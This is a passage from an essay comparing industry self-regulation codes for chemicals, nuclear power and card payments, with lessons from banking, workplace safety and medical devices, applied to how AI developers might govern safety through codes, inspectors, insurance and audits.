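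Defenders reply that an assessment describes one moment, and a company that stops following the standard the next month can't blame it for a breach. They also argue, with good reason, that the standard helps against ordinary attacks, since a thief who relies on default passwords will fail at a shop that has changed them, even if a more skilled thief would succeed. Another benefit is that the requirements can push shops to hand the risky work to a specialist, as the commenter on Karnofsky's call says he did. If thousands of small shops do this, thieves have fewer places to steal card numbers from, although a breach at a specialist such as Heartland is then much larger.

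The complaint about liability is partly right, because PCI DSS is meant to make careless shops pay. That is useful as long as the shops that pass are safer. It becomes a problem when a company gains legal protection by completing the checklist, because it then has less reason to look for dangers the checklist leaves out. Nevada, for example, requires companies that accept cards to follow PCI DSS, and protects those that do from damages after a breach unless they were grossly negligent or acted deliberately.

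### How the three codes compare

| | Responsible Care | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | PCI DSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Bhopal and falling public trust | Three Mile Island | Card theft and overlapping security programmes |
| Who writes the rules | The trade association | The institute, which the operators fund | The card networks' council |
| Who inspects | At first the company itself; since 2003, an auditor it chooses | The institute's staff and people from other operators | An assessor for large shops; many small ones assess themselves |
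| Penalty | Expulsion, rarely if ever used in the early years | Embarrassment, higher insurance costs, a report to the regulator | Charges through the bank, or loss of card payments |
| Public disclosure | Some performance figures since the reforms of the early 2000s | Grades stay private | Most assessments stay private |
| Government threat | New laws | A regulator that can shut a plant | Some state laws; the networks need little help |
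| Measured effect | Pollution no better and perhaps worse; fewer accidents; no clear effect of certification on emissions | Safety improved, but nobody can isolate the institute's share | No reliable estimate |

The institute has the best reputation of the three but the weakest evidence about its effect, because every operator belongs to it, leaving no non-members to compare. Responsible Care has the best evidence and the most disappointing results. King and Lenox could expose its weakness only because the government collected data on both members and non-members, so ranking the codes on reputation alone would be a mistake.

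King and Lenox conclude that a code probably needs penalties from "informed outsiders", people who can judge a company's performance but don't belong to its industry. Nuclear power fits this only partly, because its inspectors were insiders. They knew what to look for, and an outside regulator could act when a company ignored them. The card networks are outsiders to the shops, but they have a financial interest in who bears the losses.

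### What banks and medical devices add

An international banking standard lets the largest banks choose, within a permitted range, how large a financial buffer to keep against failure. A speaker at the workshop behind *Repurposing the Wheel* said that banks typically choose the riskiest option allowed because it is the most profitable. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that writers of standards should expect this. If an AI standard allowed between one and ten successful attacks in a thousand, the committee should assume that many developers would aim for ten.

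They also suggest that public lists could shame careless AI companies and countries. An international body against money laundering publishes such lists, and 72 of the 98 countries it had named later reformed enough to come off them. Some might have reformed anyway. Besides embarrassing a country, a listing may make banks more suspicious of payments from it. A list of careless AI developers would probably need a similar consequence, such as losing government contracts.

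Under America's workplace safety programme, a small company can ask for a free consultant, who doesn't report violations to the inspectors, and inspections stop while the company corrects its problems. An AI code could copy this for small developers, who might otherwise hide a weakness they don't know how to fix. It would be harder to justify for a large developer already selling a dangerous model.

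American regulators may approve a medical device quickly if it closely resembles an approved one. After many small changes, the latest device can be very different from the one originally tested. AI developers change their models far more often, so a code would have to specify when a series of small updates requires a new test.

### What AI developers have and lack

Advanced AI resembles nuclear power in that a few companies dominate it and one company's accident can damage them all. Only six companies signed the White House accord, so each has a large stake in the industry's reputation.

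But AI developers compete much more fiercely than American nuclear operators did in the 1980s. Those operators mostly sold electricity in their own regions at government-approved prices, so an engineer could inspect another company's control room without learning anything that would help win its customers. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's filter might learn something worth a lot of money. A scandal at one AI company may also send customers to its rivals, which would partly offset the harm they suffer from damage to the industry's reputation. Inspectors would probably have to come from an independent body, with strict limits on what they could pass on.

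Developers also have no common fund that makes each pay for another's disaster. An insurer owned by all of them could give each a financial stake in the others' safety and demand inspections as a condition of cover. Premiums would be hard to set, as for any AI insurer, but nuclear insurers also started with very few accidents on record.

Governments put much less pressure on AI companies than on nuclear plant operators. AI companies face state fines and voluntary federal tests, while the nuclear regulator can shut a plant. The companies that signed the accord will choose their own auditors, as chemical companies did after 2003. Illinois's audit law would be more effective if someone also checked the auditors.

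Von Knebel finds Responsible Care somewhat encouraging because its rules started weak and became stricter. He suggests that AI companies might safely start with a weak code too, though he warns that it could create a false sense of security. His optimism is hard to share because American chemical companies took 14 years to move from rating themselves to requiring outside certificates. If AI developers took as long, counting from the first frontier safety framework in 2023, they would start requiring outside certificates in 2037.

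AI also has no equivalent of the chemical industry's emissions data, so researchers have no common measure for testing whether companies that signed the accord became safer than those that didn't. Lawmakers could require companies to report such a measure before anyone agrees on a safe level. Chemical companies had to report their emissions from 1987, two years before the American industry adopted its code.
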